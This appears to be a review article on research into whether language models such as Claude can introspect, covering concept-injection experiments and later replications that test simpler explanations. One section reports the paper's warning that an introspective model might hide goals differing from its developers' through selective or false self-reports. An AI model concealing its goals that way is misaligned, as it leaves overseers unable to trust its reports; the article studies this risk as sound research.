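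Lindsey considers it possible that a model keeps a general representation of its own thoughts and can answer any question about them, but says his experiments provide no evidence for that. He thinks the most mundane explanation is a number of separate circuits, each serving one narrow task and perhaps repurposed from another function. For the main experiment, he suggests a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. What counts as normal depends on the prompt, so the mechanism can't simply compare activations with one fixed pattern. It may also respond to only certain kinds of departure, since the model detects some concepts more readily than others. It is unclear why training would produce such a mechanism. Nobody injects concepts during training, so it must have developed for another purpose.

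*A global workspace in language models* presents evidence for a small set of internal patterns that many parts of the network share and that Claude can report on. This gives some support to a less fragmented view of introspection, though these shared concepts could still feed several narrow circuits.

Lindsey's remarks to journalists were sometimes stronger than the claims in his paper. He told VentureBeat that the model "has this one step of meta" and that it "knows that this is what it's thinking about". That sounds like metacognitive representation, the one condition in his definition that he says he did not demonstrate directly. The indirect evidence for it comes mostly from the main experiment, where the model has to turn an injected concept into a "yes". In the same interview, he also said he knew of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would allow each result. The two remarks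 are compatible if the "step of meta" is just a calculation about whether a concept fits its context.

He also lists four limitations:

- He used only one or a few prompt templates for each experiment, and the results may depend heavily on the wording.
- Injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in training, so it may misrepresent how well the model introspects in ordinary use.
- The concept vectors are imperfect and may mean something more to the model than the intended word.
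- The Claude models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one does better than another.

The second seems the most serious for anyone who wants to rely on a model's explanations, because detecting a foreign pattern is a different task from describing a normal one. As a LessWrong commenter put it, someone who feels a tap on the shoulder isn't necessarily aware of their heartbeat. The artificial setting could also make models look worse at introspection than they are. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the task was new to the models and they had to introspect within a single forward pass.

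The fourth limitation concerns whether introspection will improve in future models. The paper says that introspective ability "may continue to develop" as models improve, while Anthropic's post calls further growth "likely" because the most capable models did best. The evidence for this trend was already thin, and the control experiment, in which those models had no advantage, weakens it further. A better reason to expect improvement, which Lindsey gave VentureBeat, is that developers could directly train models to introspect.

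### Honest reports, concealment and consciousness

If such training worked, a model might be able to say how sure it is, point out gaps in its reasoning and explain its motives. Lindsey likes that anyone can ask a model how it reached an answer, whereas tracing its activations takes specialists. He also sees a safety benefit, and told Transformer that it is bad if one part of a model is doing something dangerous and another part "doesn't know that's happening".

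The same ability could help a model mislead people. The paper warns that an introspective model might recognise that its goals differ from its developers' and learn to hide this by reporting selectively or falsely. Researchers might then have to shift effort from working out a model's mechanisms to building "lie detectors" for its accounts of itself. The paper doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh this risk. Lindsey told both outlets that he thinks they do, but Transformer adds that this holds only if people can verify what models report.

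Lindsey told VentureBeat that, for now, nobody should rely on a model's account of its own reasoning. He also said that people shouldn't dismiss models' introspective claims out of hand, since some are accurate. The first piece of advice is more useful to users who can't see the model's activations, because they can't tell from a reply alone whether such a claim is accurate.

The paper advises against strong inferences about consciousness. Theories disagree about whether introspection matters to consciousness. Higher-order thought theories hold that a conscious state requires a representation of that state, so metacognitive representation would be relevant, though perhaps not sufficient. The results may have no bearing under theories that require a biological brain. Lindsey allows that they could arguably count as evidence for "access consciousness", which means only that information is available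 for reasoning and report. They do not directly address whether Claude has subjective experience. Anthropic writes in its post that the results "don't tell us" whether Claude might be conscious.

Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports Lindsey as saying that the models are starting to be introspective "like humans", but Anthropic's post says the company has no evidence that they introspect in the same way as humans or to the same extent. Axios also reports that Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction connotations, and quotes him saying that users talk to "a character that the model is playing". This raises the question, which the paper leaves open, of whether a model ties the states it reports to the assistant character in particular or could report them equally well as someone else's.

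## Do later tests show introspection or something simpler?

Lindsey's main experiment shows that Claude Opus 4.1 can sometimes report an injected concept before its words reveal it, but not how it does so. Other groups have since repeated the experiment to find out. Nearly all of them used open-weight models, because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. Their explanations range from a crude push towards the word "yes" to a mechanism for spotting disturbances, and more than one may be true of the same model.

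### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey found that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a more sensitive measure on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers injected a concept into one sentence, asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

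With no injection, "YES" trailed "NO" by 3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer narrowed the gap by 3.19, and by 3.22 when the model instead had to answer factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the injection's effect on the answer did not depend on the question.

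The paper reports 97.3% detection accuracy for that strongest injection, but this counts any trial in which "YES" rose relative to "NO". "NO" was still ahead by about 0.8 on average, so the model would usually have denied noticing anything. Lindsey's Claude models actually said yes, so Hahami and colleagues haven't explained away his result, and they acknowledge that larger models may differ.

The later tests do expose a gap in Lindsey's control. He counted answers, so he could have missed a push toward "yes" that was too weak to overturn a confident "no". Suppose "yes" starts 10 logits behind "no" on the breathing question and 2 behind on the injection question. A push of 3.2 logits on both would raise the chance of a "yes" from almost nothing to 0.1% on the breathing question and from 12% to 77% on the injection question. But a model with a 12% chance of saying "yes" without a push would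 also raise about 12 false alarms in 100 control trials, and Lindsey's production models raised none. A shared push could still explain his result, but only if it could overturn a fairly firm "no" about injections without changing the other 20 answers.

Questions closer to the injection prompt make a better control. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether *another* model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. Even at layers where it said yes more often about itself, some injections led it to affirm absurd claims. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at those layers, so the push toward saying yes accounts for some of the detections but probably not all.

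*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Injections shifted the model's answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, compared with a maximum of 39.1 for the question about injection in the same comparison. Injections seem to change a model's answers most when the model is already unsure. *Introspection or entropy?*, which also compares shifts on introspective and factual questions, concludes that current open models fail the tests needed to distinguish introspection from reports that merely correlate with an internal state.

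Hahami and colleagues then used a task that could not be answered with "yes". They showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which sentence it was in. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy compared with 50% by chance. Both results held only when the concept was injected in the first few layers. With injections in later layers, the model did no better than chance.

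A general bias towards answering "yes" can't explain how the model gives the right sentence number. But the model may not need to know anything about its own state to do so. When the researchers made the injection at one early layer, every attention head in the next layer shifted its attention towards the altered sentence. A sentence that draws attention is a likely answer to almost any question about which sentence stands out. A useful test would be to ask the model which sentence is the most interesting and see whether it gives the same number.

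### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using his 50 words and 771 others. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Qwen named the concept correctly in at most 13.9% of usable replies at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. These rates leave out garbled replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, so they aren't directly comparable with his 20%.

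If a model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should include near misses, such as "volcano" for "avalanche". Instead, "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when it is simply told to name a word. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whichever concept the researchers had injected.

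Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", rather as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without registering what is burning. On this account, the model names the right concept only because the injection keeps pulling its words that way. Three further experiments on timing and hints support them, though not equally well:

- They replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
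- They stopped the injection just before the reply. Detection barely changed, while mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections in the later layers.
- They measured where the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

The second result has an exception at layers 20 to 40, where stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. This range includes the layers with the best evidence for real detection, which is that the model says yes more often about itself than about another model. The timing result also fits a model that reads the concept slowly.

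Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that information about the concept survives. They injected one of nine concepts, removed the injection, and asked Qwen to pick the concept's number from a freshly shuffled list. With the most favourable prompt, intermediate layers carried 1.66 bits of information about the answer, of the 3.17 needed to identify it perfectly. The model picked "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces without the model recognising them as such, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree.

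Lederman and Mahowald don't think this makes detection any less introspective. They compare it to a well-known theory of human introspection, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details. It also fits Lindsey's view that noticing an injection is more impressive than naming it.

### Sensitivity to anything odd

In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual is also happening in every trial with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two with "gaslight" trials. These add no vector, but the prompt opens with a string of statements such as "You are obsessed with [concept]", followed by the usual explanation and question. A model that detects interventions on its activations should not report one in these trials.

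Qwen2.5-72B, one of the five open-weight models tested, almost never reported an injection under any condition. The other four often wrongly reported an injection in the gaslight trials. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection in each kind of trial. In the last row, the models could also answer that the prompt had manipulated them.

| Model | Possible answers | No intervention | Real injection | Prompt only |
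|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 2 | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

The Gemma result is the most striking, since the prompt alone produced over four times as many reports as real injections did. But the model had only two answers to choose from, and "you injected a thought" is a defensible reply when it has just been told that it can't stop thinking about sushi, because the prompt has, in a sense, put that thought there.

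The version with three answers is fairer. In it, Llama-3.1-70B called real injections "prompt manipulation" almost as often as "injection" (37.6% against 40.2%), which Singh and colleagues count as a failure. But its reports weren't random, because it claimed an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when there was only a misleading prompt. The researchers also tried another wording, and with that one the model performed near chance.

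It also recognised only 27.7% of the gaslight trials as prompt manipulation, although the manipulation was in plain text at the top of the prompt. A model could spot it by reading the prompt, without any introspection, so some of the failure may come from the models misunderstanding the task.

Singh and colleagues' injections differ from Lindsey's. They used the setting at which each model did best, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. In Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 did best with injections two thirds of the way through its layers. Activations as early as layer 2 stay close to the words of the prompt, so an injection there may act much like a change to the text.

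The deeper objection applies regardless of these numbers. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state through an internal route, but nothing in the rule would represent that state *as* its own. Lindsey's random vectors make size alone an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.1, but a more elaborate trigger would raise the same problem. Singh and colleagues say that even a model that passed their own test might be using one.

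Singh and colleagues concede that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* claims only a functional ability, not the strong kind of introspection they have in mind, and Lindsey himself had suggested an anomaly detector as the mechanism. Much of the dispute is about whether such a detector counts as introspection. They also disagree about the facts, because Singh and colleagues think Lindsey's evidence doesn't show that models track interventions on their activations in particular. They could not check this on the Claude model he used.

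### A mechanism that switches off a default "no"

If detection relies on an anomaly detector, researchers should be able to find that detector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a project Lindsey advised, looked for it in Gemma-3-27B using 500 concepts and found two groups of features. "Gate" features, in later layers, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", just after the injected layer, respond more strongly to stronger injections. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance. Some are quite specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

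To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates during injection trials to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into trials with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Making the same changes to the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect in either test.

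The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts, first in one direction and then in the other. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both versions triggered detection 23.3% of the time. This is evidence against detection coming from a single direction that pushes towards "yes", because reversing the vector should then push towards "no".

This is the best evidence that detection in an open model involves more than a simple push. It doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because many of the gates respond to negative answers in general. Suppressing a general "no" could make a model agree to other things it would normally deny, which might be why Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model reported having hands.

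The detector seems to develop in post-training. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B, another open-weight model, published versions from each stage of its training. After the model had learned to imitate example replies, it still reported detecting an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. It first told the two cases apart after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, but training on only the better replies didn't work, and neither did shuffling which reply counted as better. The model evidently didn't learn this from training examples about introspection. Perhaps it learned when to say no, which gave it a stable answer that an injection could disrupt.

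Post-training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. At that rate, most of the model's positive reports would be wrong if injections were rare. Training a single vector to encourage accurate reports worked better. It raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

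The same paper also gives evidence on whether a model ties the states it reports to the assistant character. Gemma detected fewer injections when the researchers swapped or removed the speakers' roles, but still raised no false alarms. When they recast the exchange as a story or as a conversation between "Alice" and "Bob", it began to report injections when there were none. The ability therefore isn't limited to the assistant character, but it is most reliable there.

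### Detection that never reaches the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B output denials that a concept had been injected, although its intermediate layers contained evidence of the injection. They injected the concept during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected anything. The answer could then depend only on what the model had stored while processing the earlier text.

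The model almost always said no. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But the researchers also used a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same late drop in both of their much larger models, in trials where the model went on to say no.

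The model was more likely to answer "yes" when the prompt contained a text that explained how a model could draw on its earlier internal states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Other results from the same study suggest that the model didn't need to learn how introspection works. The best prompt contained meaningless filler text and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". With it, the model reached 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That question is easier, though, because the lingering concept could prompt a yes by itself. A prompt that wrongly described the injection as retraining did about as well as the accurate one, so the model apparently couldn't tell what the researchers had done to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory text lowered accuracy from 75.2%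 to 37.9%.

A low detection rate under one prompt is weak evidence of what a model's activations contain. Lindsey's 20% detection rate could understate what Opus 4.1 registers internally, although nobody has published a logit-lens test of this kind on that model.

### What has followed on Claude itself

Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a global workspace might help explain why a Claude model could name an injected concept but misdescribe how it adds numbers. The steps of addition may lie outside the small set of internal patterns that Claude reports best. This remains a guess until someone tests both kinds of report in the same model.

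Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews the year's work on concept injection. Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how far trained denials of having mental states affect the scores, and tested how much simpler explanations could account for. The results were "fairly messy", and Shiller judges that the other factors generally undermine the case for introspection. That judgment rests partly on the assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. A reader who starts out thinking introspection is more likely could reasonably find the same results inconclusive, and Shiller agrees that a definitive answer is out of reach.

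Shiller also argues that researchers with special access must now show that their own models are different, because simpler explanations account for much of what open models do. Anthropic does not appear to have published injection trials on any Claude model newer than Opus 4.1. The most useful next step would be to give a current Claude model the gaslight trials and the question about another model's injected thoughts. Outside researchers have already worked out the methods for both, but they lack Anthropic's access to Claude.
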